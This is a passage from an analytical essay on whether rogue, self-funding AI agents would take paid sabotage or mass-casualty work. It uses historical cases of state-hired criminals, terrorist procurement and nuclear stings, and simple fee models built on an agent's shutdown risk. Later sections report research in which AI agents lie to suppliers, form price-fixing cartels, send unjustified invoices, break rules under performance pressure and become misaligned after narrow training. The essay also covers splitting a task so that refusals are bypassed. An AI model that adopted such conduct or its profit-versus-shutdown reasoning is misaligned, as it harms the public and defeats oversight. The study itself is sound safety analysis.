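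Fees for sabotage seem to be lower than those for murder. In an earlier case, two young Ukrainians agreed to burn or blow up shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia for €10,000 and a BMW, according to 444.hu's *Börtönbüntetésre ítélték azt az ukrajnai fiatalt, aki az orosz katonai hírszerzés megbízásából* (2025). One of them, then a minor, set fire to the IKEA store in Vilnius in May 2024. Nobody was hurt, and a Lithuanian court later sentenced him to three years and four months. Police have also linked two of the men still wanted over the parcels to this fire.

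Recruitment has continued. LRT's *Filming drones, burning jeeps in Lithuania. Behind Russia's sabotage network* (2026) reports that tens of millions of nearly identical posts offering high pay have appeared on Telegram since the beginning of the year. Posting costs almost nothing, so the number of posts is weak evidence of how many people accept. In July 2026 a Polish court convicted a Russian activist and his wife of spying for the FSB and taking part in a parcel bomb plot, according to The Moscow Times' *Polish Court Jails Russian Activist and Wife for Spying for FSB* (2026). Teige's *Plot to Kill Kremlin Critics Reaches Court* describes the trial of six people in Vilnius over an alleged plot to kill Kremlin critics, including the Russian exile Ruslan Gabbasov.

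### What protection was worth to Evil Corp

Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group, resembles a self-funding agent more closely than these recruits do, because it worked online and already had a profitable business. *Evil Corp* (2024), a paper by Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA), estimates that the group extorted about $300 million. Before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked the group with carrying out cyberattacks and spying on NATO members. The NCA mentions no fee for this work.

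It does describe how Eduard Benderskiy, a former high-ranking FSB official, protected the group led by his son-in-law, Maksim Yakubets. After the United States sanctioned the group and charged Yakubets in December 2019, Benderskiy provided senior members with security and made sure that the Russian authorities left them alone. Five years later Yakubets was still free, despite an American reward of $5 million.

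Benderskiy could do much less for the business. Evil Corp had to give up its main malware, and its members abandoned online accounts, restricted their movements and began to distrust each other. They still had some large successes, including a $40 million ransom, the biggest on record at the time. But the group's influence declined, and from 2022 some of the remaining members were using ransomware made by others.

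A haven that lowers h may also lower π, because foreign customers, cloud companies and payment firms might refuse to deal with an agent under a hostile government's protection. If protection halved the monthly risk of the agent in the example from 1% to 0.5%, but also cut its profit from $200,000 to $100,000, its future business would still be worth $20 million, and it would have gained nothing from the protection.

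Computer Weekly reports that the NCA considered Evil Corp's relationship with the state highly unusual, and that most Russian gangs work for profit with some protection from a distance. There are a few other cases, including one mentioned by The Record in which the United States charged two FSB officers in 2017 with directing criminal hackers to break into Yahoo accounts. Evil Corp also had a family connection who could vouch for it, whereas a rogue agent would have to persuade officials that it was useful and wasn't a trap set by a foreign intelligence service.

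### Why a government would hire a rogue agent

According to Europol, states use criminals mainly because they can deny involvement and because they save money, since criminal networks already have the infrastructure and often a global reach. The GRU also relied on intermediaries, who recruited people through Telegram, because its own officers found it harder to operate in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to a Politico investigation carried in Adevărul's *Oamenii obișnuiți care fac treburile murdare ale Rusiei*. This last reason mostly doesn't apply to software, because a government's own AI agent can reach a European computer from Moscow as easily as a rogue agent can, and can hire local people online just as well.

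That leaves deniability as the most plausible attraction. *Terrorist Exploitation of AI* (Cook, Klein and Molas, 2024) predicts that AI will help states hide their sponsorship of armed groups, and notes that liability is harder to establish when nobody understands how a system works. A government could also claim that an AI had acted on its own, which has been more believable since agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

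But a government could make the same claim about an agent of its own. It could run an open-weight model on anonymously rented servers and stage an attack that looked rogue while keeping control throughout. It could also use a model without refusal training, so it wouldn't need an outside agent just to find a willing one. A government with competent engineers would therefore gain little from hiring an agent that nobody controls.

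A government might still hire a rogue agent that already has access to a network the government wants to enter, or that has accounts with a long and innocent history. A poor or isolated government might be unable to run capable models itself. Officials might also want to hide an operation from the rest of their government, or fear that their staff would refuse or defect.

Deniability also has limits. In the Alinejad, parcel and Evil Corp cases, Western authorities publicly named the government they held responsible. Iran and Russia could still deny it, and the people they had allegedly hired received the prison sentences. Some doubt about the sponsor may be enough to protect a government from serious retaliation for a failed murder or a warehouse fire. After an attack that killed thousands, other governments would put far more effort into finding the client and might act on weaker proof.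 They might also punish a government merely for hosting the agent. The United States overthrew the Taliban in 2001 for sheltering al-Qaeda, although the Taliban had not planned the September 11 attacks.

Hired people have been unreliable too. Mehdiyev sent his superiors photographs and videos of his preparations, which later helped convict them. UNN's *Lithuanian prosecutors have charged five individuals linked to Russia with terrorism* reports that Lithuanian intelligence believes the GRU wants to make its operations less "chaotic". A program would not be stopped for a traffic violation, which might appeal to an agency that is tired of amateurs.

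However, an agent can leave records on every server it uses, and one that works only for money has no reason to keep a client's secret if somebody offers more than the client pays. The American reward for Yakubets was ten times the fee offered for killing Alinejad. An agent might need a human partner to collect such a reward, but it could blackmail the client without one.

The client would therefore be tempted to delete the agent once the work was done, much more so after a massacre than after a data theft. An agent that foresaw this would trust the promise of protection least for mass-casualty jobs, where it would most need protection. Suppose it expects a 50% chance of being deleted right after the job and, if it survives, the reliable haven described above. The agent with a 1% monthly risk would then want $0.8 million instead of working for nothing, while the agent with a 10% risk would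 still need no fee.

### From single killings to mass killing

Most documented cases of governments hiring criminals involve the murder of one person, sabotage or spying. Europol compares the pattern to a woodpecker weakening a tree with many small strikes. Governments that work this way want each incident to look too minor or too uncertain to justify a strong response, and mass killing would defeat that purpose. These cases therefore show that governments will hire outsiders for violence, but they are poor evidence that governments want to hire them for massacres.

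The parcels come closest, because a fire in the air could have killed the crew and people on the ground, and whoever planned it must have accepted that risk. Investigators in Lithuania also seized explosives equivalent to more than six kilograms of TNT, which they think could have been meant for other attacks. Even so, someone whose main aim was to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to choose a cargo plane.

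Governments that want to kill many people usually have soldiers or intelligence officers to do it. The man convicted of the Lockerbie bombing, which killed 270 people in 1988, was a Libyan intelligence officer. Iraq bought chemicals from van Anraat, but its own forces used the gas. Outsiders have been most useful to such governments when they supplied something the governments couldn't make themselves. A rogue agent's most worrying government client is therefore probably one that has already decided on mass killing but lacks some of the expertise.

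Governments have sometimes used criminals to do the killing itself. In the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s, Serbian state security supported Željko Ražnatović, a bank robber known as Arkan, whose paramilitaries murdered civilians in Croatia and Bosnia. He got money, plunder and a safe home in Belgrade, so he was both paid and protected. He was also a nationalist fighting in a war, and might have done it for less. A UN tribunal indicted him in 1997, but Serbia never handed him over, and a gunman shot him dead in a Belgrade hotel in January 2000.

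## Whether the clients would buy and the agents would deliver

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that spent about five years trying to kill on a large scale, looked more like a good customer for a rogue agent than almost any other group. The terrorism analyst Peter Bergen writes in a 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point that the cult had tens of thousands of followers, received hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and recruited talented scientists.

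### What Aum Shinrikyo bought and what it did itself

The cult was used to buying from outsiders. It ordered chemicals and laboratory equipment through front companies and imported a helicopter from Russia. Kiyohide Hayakawa, a senior member who travelled to Russia more than 20 times, asked in writing what a nuclear warhead costs and listed several prices, but there is no sign that anyone sold him one.

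Aum Shinrikyo left the weapons work to its own members. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror* dates the first weapons laboratory to 1990, after the cult had failed in elections. Nobody noticed its biological attacks that year, and another in 1993 injured no one. Its nerve gas attacks killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, far fewer than one would expect from so much money and effort.

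Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took Aum Shinrikyo's failure as a sign that biological mass killing is considerably harder than many people had claimed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, pointed to a lack of practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He and his colleagues had interviewed cult members, some on death row, for the study that became *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012).

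The cult's organisation made things worse. Members owed their positions to the leader, Shoko Asahara, so they had little reason to tell him when something didn't work. Secrecy kept them from asking outside specialists for help. They also rushed preparations for the subway attack because they expected a police raid.

A rogue agent might have helped with some of this, since it could have given technical advice without joining the cult and would have had no position under Asahara to lose. But an agent that is paid for as long as the client stays hopeful also has a reason to tell the client what he wants to hear. Repeated failures did not dissuade Aum, as Bleek found in *CNS Issue Brief*, so it would have been a profitable customer for such an agent. It is less clear that Aum would have trusted an anonymous adviser with its plans, since it had members killed for trying to leave.

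### What other groups could pay, and whom they trust

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks for the US government, estimated that al-Qaeda spent about $30 million a year before the attacks and that the plot itself cost between $400,000 and $500,000. In the earlier example, the agent with a 10% monthly risk of shutdown would do the dangerous job for $0.5 million, and the agent with a 1% risk would do it for $3.2 million. The whole budget of the deadliest terrorist attack in history would have been barely enough to hire the first agent, and hiring the second would have taken about a tenth of al-Qaeda's annual spending.

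Smaller groups could afford much less. The British government estimated that the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people, cost less than £8,000 to carry out. A client with that budget could hire only an agent that was barely covering its costs, and that agent probably wouldn't be competent.

Having money hasn't been enough for terrorists to get very powerful weapons. The Islamic State taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen describes its chemical weapons as crude. Most terrorists prefer methods that are easy and reliable, and someone planning a shooting has little need for a contractor who charges half a million dollars. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando. The anthrax attacks of 2001, which the FBI attributed to a leading US weapons researcher, killed about a tenth as many.

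Al-Qaeda did try to buy something more ambitious in the 1990s. According to *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (Zaitseva and Hand, 2003), Jamal al-Fadl, a Sudanese member, helped to arrange a $1.5 million purchase of uranium in Khartoum. He saw a metal cylinder with writing on it, but it isn't clear what was inside. US officials thought that al-Qaeda tended to buy the wrong material. Al-Fadl later stole about $110,000 from the group, and after bin Laden found out, he went to the American authorities and became a witness. Al-Qaeda could hardly expect a stranger's software to be more reliable than its own member had been.

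Terrorists know that a stranger may be an infiltrator. Hegghammer (2013), in *The Recruiter's Dilemma*, found that al-Qaeda's recruiters in Saudi Arabia looked for signs of trustworthiness that an infiltrator would find hard to fake, such as experience of fighting abroad. An anonymous AI agent has no such past to show, and it could be a police operation. Human Rights Watch reported in *Illusion of Justice* (2014) that nearly 30% of more than 500 US federal terrorism convictions since September 2001 had come from stings in which an informant played an active part. In many such cases the supposed supplier of the bomb worked for the FBI. According to Ynetnews, US officials said that government agents were posing as arms brokers at more than 20 undercover companies.

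### What an open-weight model already offers

A client that wants help from AI can run an open-weight model privately instead of hiring an agent. No host would see its questions, and no seller could cheat it or inform on it. A rogue agent usually has no more capable model to offer. If the agent runs on a hosted model, it is subject to the host's controls, and if it runs on an open-weight model, the client could get the same one for free. The agent would have a more capable model of its own only if it or someone else had stolen one from an AI company.

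That advantage wouldn't last long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and a client as patient as Aum could wait that long. The gap may be wider in dangerous subjects if developers remove material about them from the training data, and even four months could matter to a group that expects arrest. Clients may also have less reason to wait, because some existing models don't reliably refuse. Bergen cites a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which a third of 27 AI models gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack.

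The agent's remaining selling points are mostly things it has built up around the model, which may include money, accounts with a long history, rented servers and people it has hired before. It may also be better at finishing work than a group without programmers. But that group could learn from its allies instead. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, who had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and found that they got their technical support from Islamic State members they already trusted, who had trained them in person.

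### How far advice can replace practice

An online seller also can't do a client's laboratory work. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI advice helps with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models while attempting tasks that together resembled part of a virologist's work.

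In the AI group, 5.2% completed the main series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the AI models may have helped quite a lot or slightly hindered. Only about nine people in the two groups completed the series, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect on completion, the result that matters most.

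The trial ran from June to August 2025, so its models are now more than a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. Its participants were also novices, whereas Aum had trained scientists who might have made better use of advice. The result is decent evidence that the AI of 2025 didn't turn beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence about what a current agent could do for a skilled team.

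An agent could hire people to do physical work, but any of them might make mistakes or talk to the police. The client would still have to obtain materials and keep them hidden.

These limits reduce the fee an agent could charge. If a group would pay $10 million for certain success, help that raises its chance of success by five percentage points is worth at most $500,000 to it. A group as rich as Aum could pay that, but it would have to believe the agent's account of how much the agent would help.

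### Taking the money and doing nothing

An anonymous seller may profit most by taking the client's money and doing no work. Besa Mafia, a darknet site active until 2016, claimed to offer Albanian hitmen. Customers paid in bitcoin, and the site then made excuses for not carrying out the killings. Even after hackers published its messages, there was no sign that it had arranged any murders.

One customer, Stephen Allwine of Minnesota, paid thousands of dollars to have his wife killed. No killer came, and the FBI learned of the order and warned her, but in November 2016 Allwine shot and killed her himself. The fraud left the police a useful record. A terrorist group that lost its money to a rogue agent might similarly carry out an attack itself by simpler means.

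Sellers of nuclear material often deceive their customers too. *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking* (Zaitseva, 2007) describes sellers who offered parts of smoke detectors as weapons-grade plutonium. Groups of criminals resold some goods to one another at rising prices until the last group found no buyer and bore the loss. Not all of these sellers were lying, since many knew little about what they had.

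Fraud would be especially easy to hide in the work a weapons programme might want from an agent. A customer can test software by running it, but if an experiment fails, the customer can't easily tell whether the advice was bad or its own people made a mistake. The agent could blame the laboratory and sell another round of advice. Even an agent that meant to deliver might fail, as the best models in the freelance tests usually did.

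Clients could partly protect themselves by starting with a small test job, paying in stages, or leaving the money with a third party until they were satisfied. Darknet markets hold payments this way for drug buyers, but many ban the most dangerous trades, and using one would mean that a terrorist group had to tell another stranger about the deal. The seller needs protection too. In 1999 a criminal group in St Petersburg offered Yevgeniy Balan, who worked on a Russian nuclear icebreaker, $100,000 for a radioactive substance. Zaitseva and Hand report that the group had apparently lost interest by the time he had stolen it, and the police arrested him while he was looking for another buyer. A sensible agent would therefore ask for an advance, but a larger advance would also give it more to gain by disappearing.

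### Selling the client to the authorities

An agent that has taken an advance could earn still more by informing on the client. The US State Department's Rewards for Justice programme says it has paid more than $250 million to over 125 people for information about terrorism and other threats. This comes to about $2 million each, roughly four times what the September 11 plot cost. A few large payments, such as $30 million for the whereabouts of Saddam Hussein's sons, raise the average. But an informant whose tip led to Ramzi Yousef, who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, also received about $2 million.

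Take the earlier $2 million job, and suppose that the client pays half in advance. Suppose also that an agent that informs has a 30% chance of collecting a $2 million reward, which is worth $0.6 million to it on average. The first column subtracts the job's costs and the expected loss from shutdown:

| Monthly shutdown risk | Do the job | Keep the advance and do nothing | Keep the advance and inform |
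|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −$1.2 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 5% | $1.2 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |
| 10% | $1.5 million | $1.0 million | $1.6 million |

All three agents earn the most by informing on the client, including the two that would otherwise do the job. The third agent has the most to lose and would never do the job, but it still has good reason to accept the money. A client who finds an agent willing to talk about murder therefore learns very little about whether it will help.

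The table assumes that an agent can safely betray its client, which may not be true. An agent that contacts the police reveals that it exists. If doing so added five percentage points to its chance of shutdown, the agent with a 1% monthly risk would expect to lose another $1 million and would do better not to report the client. An offer of money for reporting therefore works better if it comes with a promise not to shut down the agent. The agent might also have nothing useful to tell the police if the client is anonymous.

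Some people have reported would-be killers without a large reward. Bob Innes, a Californian who owns the joke website Rent-A-Hitman, passes serious requests to the police, and some of the people who sent them have gone to prison. In Russia in 2003, a man asked employees of a chemical plant in the Kirov region for 15 kilograms of uranium, and they agreed to sell it for about $3,000. Zaitseva (2010) writes in *Nuclear Trafficking* that the police learned of the deal only because a local businessman, invited to help negotiate, told them. She doubts that anyone would otherwise have discovered it.

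A profit-seeking agent doesn't have a person's usual reasons for calling the police, but it also has fewer reasons to be loyal. It has no friends in the group and no family that the client can threaten. The prospect of more work might keep it quiet, but a client planning one large attack can't promise much of that.

### Jobs that hide their purpose

A client who fears fraud and informers can reduce both risks by not telling the agent what the job is for. An agent that doesn't know the purpose can't sell that information, and the prospect of repeat business gives it a reason to do the work well.

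Smugglers already use people this way. *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region* (Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, 2014) reports that Georgian officials believed professionals had sent couriers across the border from Armenia with small radioactive capsules as a test, without telling them what they were carrying. Zaitseva points out that a courier need know only the two or three people he deals with, so his arrest exposes little of the network. The Russian parcel plots and A. Q. Khan's orders for centrifuge parts seem to have worked similarly.

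AI models have the same weakness. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can misuse several models together even if each is safe on its own. So an agent that would refuse to knowingly help with a massacre might still translate a document or write a program used in one, without knowing its purpose.

However, somebody has to divide the work and combine the results, which takes much of the knowledge that a weak group lacks. Aum's scientists could perhaps have written a list of harmless-looking questions for outsiders. A group without scientists wouldn't know what to ask, and if it explained its problem to an agent, it would reveal its purpose. Disguise therefore works better for routine services than for the expertise that would most help a mass-casualty plot.

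It also matters whether the agents share information. Copies in one lineage with a common memory might notice that five small jobs from five customers are parts of one project. A client could prevent this by hiring unrelated agents, if it could tell which agents were related. The agents would also have to want to know, and an agent that lives on small jobs loses time and customers by investigating them.

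### Undercover buyers

Any experienced seller will suspect that a client who is open about wanting to kill many people is working with the police. Bout, al-Kassar and Ebisawa all dealt with fake customers, and nuclear smuggling provides more examples. Zaitseva writes that when sellers first brought radioactive material from the former Soviet Union to Central Europe in the early 1990s, hoping to find a market, they seem to have met mainly security services and journalists posing as buyers.

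None of the main studies counts how many buyers were undercover officers. The closest figure comes from Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, who examined 130 cases around the Black Sea between 1991 and 2012 in which someone hoped to profit from nuclear or other radioactive material. Police or intelligence agencies stopped 118 (91%), and border guards stopped the other 12. Officers often pose as buyers in such operations, but the 118 cases also include other kinds of police work, so the 91% doesn't measure the share of buyers who were undercover officers.

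Real buyers are hard to find in the records. Zaitseva studied 40 cases from 2001 to 2005 that appeared to involve organised crime. Investigators did not identify a final user in any of them, and in more than 80% nobody could establish where the material was going either. In one case, from March 2001, Moscow police seized a $250,000 down payment for radioactive caesium from buyers they described as being from a Middle Eastern country. This looks like real demand, but the buyers may have been planning to resell the caesium. Mic's *Eastern European Criminal Gangs Tried to Sell Radioactive Material* mentions a real buyer in Georgia in 2012. This may refer to a case that April in which two Turkish men tried to buy radioactive sources in the port of Batumi. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler think that these men, too, probably wanted to resell the sources.

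Fake buyers are overrepresented in the records, because sellers are easiest to catch while they look for a buyer, and a seller with a real order doesn't have to look. According to Zaitseva, Russia's security service estimated in the mid-1990s that the authorities could intercept only 30 to 40% of stolen nuclear material. Some of the rest may have reached a real buyer, or may still be unsold.

Stings also changed the market for smuggled nuclear material. In August 1994 a Colombian who had sold a sample to a German undercover agent brought more than 360 grams of plutonium from Moscow to Munich on a passenger flight. After the scandal that followed, Germany stopped such operations, and the number of recorded smuggling incidents worldwide fell by about half. There may have been less smuggling, or police may have caught less of it. In an interview with Trimmer in *Facts and myths about nuclear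 materials trafficking*, the nuclear analyst Robert Kelley says that government stings have created a market in some cases. A sting on a rogue agent would carry the same danger, since the agent may start buying materials or breaking into computers before police can stop it.

Most of the nuclear stings that followed were more cautious and began with a tip that somebody was already selling, but even these can go wrong. The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Black Market With Suspected Russian Links Seeks Islamic State Extremists* (2015) reports that police in Moldova repeatedly made arrests early in a deal, which gave the ringleaders time to escape, possibly with most of the material.

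### Whether stings would deter agents

The threat of stings fits easily into the acceptance rule. Let g be the share of apparent mass-casualty clients who are undercover officers. Suppose that these officers always trace the agent and never pay, and that a genuine client leads investigators to it with probability d₀. The agent accepts if

(1 − g) × F − C > (g + (1 − g) × d₀) × s × V

With the $2 million fee, $200,000 of costs, d₀ at 0.2 and s at 0.5, the agent with a 1% monthly risk of shutdown refuses even if there are no stings. The agent with a 5% risk refuses if g is above 39%, and the agent with a 10% risk refuses if g is above 57%. If undercover buyers were as common as they seem to have been in nuclear smuggling, all three would probably refuse.

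An agent that barely supports itself is harder to deter. With a continuation value of $14,000, it would accept the job until g reached about 90%, and would refuse beyond that only because it expected to spend more on the job than it earned. If the client paid the costs in advance, no number of stings would deter it. Undercover buyers sometimes pay advances to be convincing, as they did with al-Kassar.

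Nuclear smugglers show a similar pattern, though researchers disagree about how strong it is. Kershner (2014), in *Trafficking Nuclear and Radiological Materials*, argues that the risks keep large criminal organisations out and leave the trade to opportunists and local criminals. Zaitseva thinks organised crime may be more involved than arrests suggest, because professionals are better at avoiding detection. The dispute is partly over definitions, since many of the groups she counts as organised crime may have as few as three members.

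The people still in the trade don't seem to have learned much caution. *The Trust Paradox in Nuclear Smuggling* (Murauskaite, 2015) examines a case in which smugglers worked with near strangers and made no effort to check their backgrounds, motives or qualifications. An AI agent could be more careful, but demanding proof of identity would drive away real terrorists as well as the police.

Stings against agents could take very little work, since an officer could send the same offer to thousands of them in an afternoon. This would greatly raise g among clients who admit what they want. It would not help against clients who hide their aims unless the police also sent out disguised jobs and pursued the agents that failed to ask obvious questions.

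## How today's AI models respond to harmful paid work

The acceptance rule describes an agent that cares only about money. A real rogue agent would run on a language model that a company had trained, and losing its controller wouldn't change that model. If the model had learned to refuse certain requests, it might still refuse them when they came from a mass-casualty client.

### What refusal training leaves in a rogue agent

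In refusal training, a developer typically shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then has it answer many more requests and rewards it for refusing the harmful ones and helping with the rest. This changes the model's parameters, which also store its knowledge of subjects such as French and accounting. The instruction to earn money, however, may be only a few lines of text that the model reads before it starts work, so an agent can have a goal that conflicts with its training.

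If its refusals persist, the size of the fee hardly matters. A model that won't help with a massacre doesn't weigh $2 million against its continuation value, so the client can't win it over by offering more. But refusals are rarely perfectly reliable. If the model refuses each request with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − qⁿ

If a model refuses each request with probability q = 0.99, a client who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a yes. This figure treats the attempts as independent, but an agent with a memory may recognise the client. A long job also gives the model many chances to stop. If it has a 5% chance of refusing at each of 20 steps, it will finish only 36% of such jobs.

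Profit-seeking agents could also become less likely to refuse harmful work over time. Earning money doesn't by itself change a model's parameters, but many agents keep notes for later sessions. An agent that writes down that a dishonest practice paid well may treat the note as guidance, and could come to see requests it would once have refused as normal. A Level 4 agent, which can revise its own tools and code, might even retrain its model on its most profitable jobs. Either process would probably begin with fraud, like the drift into crime that Qu and colleagues describe. The danger to the public would then depend on how much more willing an agent that tolerates fraud becomes to commit other crimes.

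Finally, people can remove the safeguards on open-weight models, so somebody may have removed the agent's refusals before releasing it. The acceptance rule would then apply in full, unless the model had some other disposition against killing.

### Lying and price-fixing in simulated businesses

The company Andon Labs tests how models behave when their only instruction is to make money. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

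Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the newest results, from September. Each of the three new models started with $500 and played the solo version six times, then the models competed against each other in four Arena games. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up.

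| Model | Average final balance, solo | Lies to suppliers | Price-fixing in the Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | None | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | None |

In one run, Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda but falsely told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its own supplier had refused. The competitor matched that price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and recorded this as a policy in its notes, a small example of how an agent's notes could gradually make it less scrupulous. An agent that ran for years could carry such a policy from one job to the next.

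Models that engaged in one kind of misconduct didn't always engage in others. Opus 5.5 lied to suppliers, yet it considered and rejected collusion about thirty times. GPT-6 Astra earned the most without ever lying, so lying wasn't necessary for a good result. A model's behavior also doesn't reliably predict its successor's, since Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, had joined cartels in every Arena game.

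TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove how a model would behave in a live business. A test with real money weakens this objection, at least for minor misconduct. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), testers gave each of seven agents a computer and a bank account holding $300, and told it to make as much money as it could in 72 hours.

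One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, offered to audit people's software. When e-mail providers blocked its advertising, it sent 50 strangers invoices for work they hadn't ordered, at $49 to $599 each and $12,350 in all. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that the invoices were "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and advertised a résumé service to them so persistently that one complained of about three messages a day.

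The seven agents earned no outside revenue and spent around $2,800 running their models. Within three days, two had resorted to spam and unjustified bills. Each model had only one run, though, and nearly all the agents were inactive most of the time.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, would not commit insurance fraud, even when testers tried to make it do so. Fable 5 did form price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulated businesses, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

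Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect an offence rather than on how much harm it does. Quiet collusion is harder to flag than outright fraud, so training may have discouraged it less. If that is right, an open request for help with a massacre should be among those that models refuse most firmly, because it is easy to recognise, but refusals would offer almost no protection against clients who disguise their purpose.

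Fable 5 also made excuses. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". Sometimes it reasoned that the customers weren't real. A euphemism would hardly fit an openly murderous job, but an agent could tell itself that the client was joking or that the police would stop the attack anyway.

Newer models don't always behave better. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), three Claude models before Opus 4.8 had lied about paying refunds, formed cartels and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 kept only the price-fixing, and did it less often. Twelve days later, Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiation.

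A rogue agent would also risk running out of money, and some of these tests include a similar threat. *Andon Labs*, a page in a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the Arena's instructions, which include a threat to shut down less profitable agents. But agents also lied often in the solo version, so the threat can't be the only cause of the lying.

The closest real case to a harmful paid order comes from Project Vend, a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its office. Employees immediately tried to make Claude misbehave, and it refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. It did so while it was supposed to be earning a profit, which is mildly encouraging. But the customers worked for Claude's developer and were mostly amusing themselves, so the trial doesn't show whether Claude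 would have accepted a harmful order for a large fee.

### Targets that conflict with rules

An agent can break a rule because somebody orders it to, or because doing so is the easiest way to reach a target. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests each scenario in two versions to separate these cases. In the mandated version, the agent has direct orders to achieve a result. In the incentivized version, it is only under pressure to score well on a performance measure and has to come up with the violation itself.

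Across 12 models, the rate of violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models were at or above 25%. The 0.0% result suggests that performance pressure doesn't inevitably make a capable agent break rules. For a population of rogue agents, however, the average may matter less than which models people build on, and someone who wants a profitable agent has no obvious reason to choose the one that breaks the fewest rules.

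Some models, under pressure, took actions that they later judged unethical. So they could recognise that an action was wrong and still take it, as an agent would if it knowingly accepted a contract from a mass-casualty client. But the models violated ordinary ethical, legal and safety constraints at work, and their training against such violations may have been much weaker than their training against helping with mass murder.

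### Openly harmful tasks

In other tests, researchers simply ask an agent to do something harmful. The best-known early example, AgentHarm (Andriushchenko et al., 2024), has 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task takes several steps with simulated tools. Many leading models of the time complied even when no one tried to trick them. Mistral Large 2 refused about 1% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 85%.

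Those models are now obsolete. OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) applied the idea to agents that operate a desktop computer. Its 150 tasks cover deliberate misuse, hidden malicious instructions and the model's own mistakes. The tested models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still complied directly with many of the requests for deliberate misuse.

A refusal rate averaged over many crimes reveals little about whether a model would help with mass killing, because a model could help with every harassment task and refuse every request about a massacre. The Tech Against Terrorism test described in the previous section is more relevant because it covered weapons and mass-casualty attacks. It shows that a model may fail to refuse even when it isn't trying to earn anything, but it doesn't show whether the models that did better would still refuse if offered payment.

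### How narrow training can spread

Training a model on one kind of bad behavior can change its behavior in unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. About 20% of the model's answers to eight selected questions unrelated to programming were then misaligned.

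*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a way to get money quickly, and argued for eradicating humanity. The recommendation about money is especially relevant to an agent that has to cover its own costs.

When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class, the broad effect essentially disappeared. The model seemed to learn less from the code itself than from what writing it implied about the writer.

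In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that models trained to give bad advice in a single field, such as car maintenance, became broadly misaligned. This happened whether the training showed the models examples of bad advice or rewarded them for giving it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying in the case of fraud because fraud depends on advice that sounds right.

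In one experiment, training a model on real coding tasks where it cheated to get a high score increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic got a worse result from similar cheating. Their model also became willing to cooperate with malicious actors, which is closer to a rogue agent accepting a terrorist's job. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the cheating from leading to other misaligned behavior.

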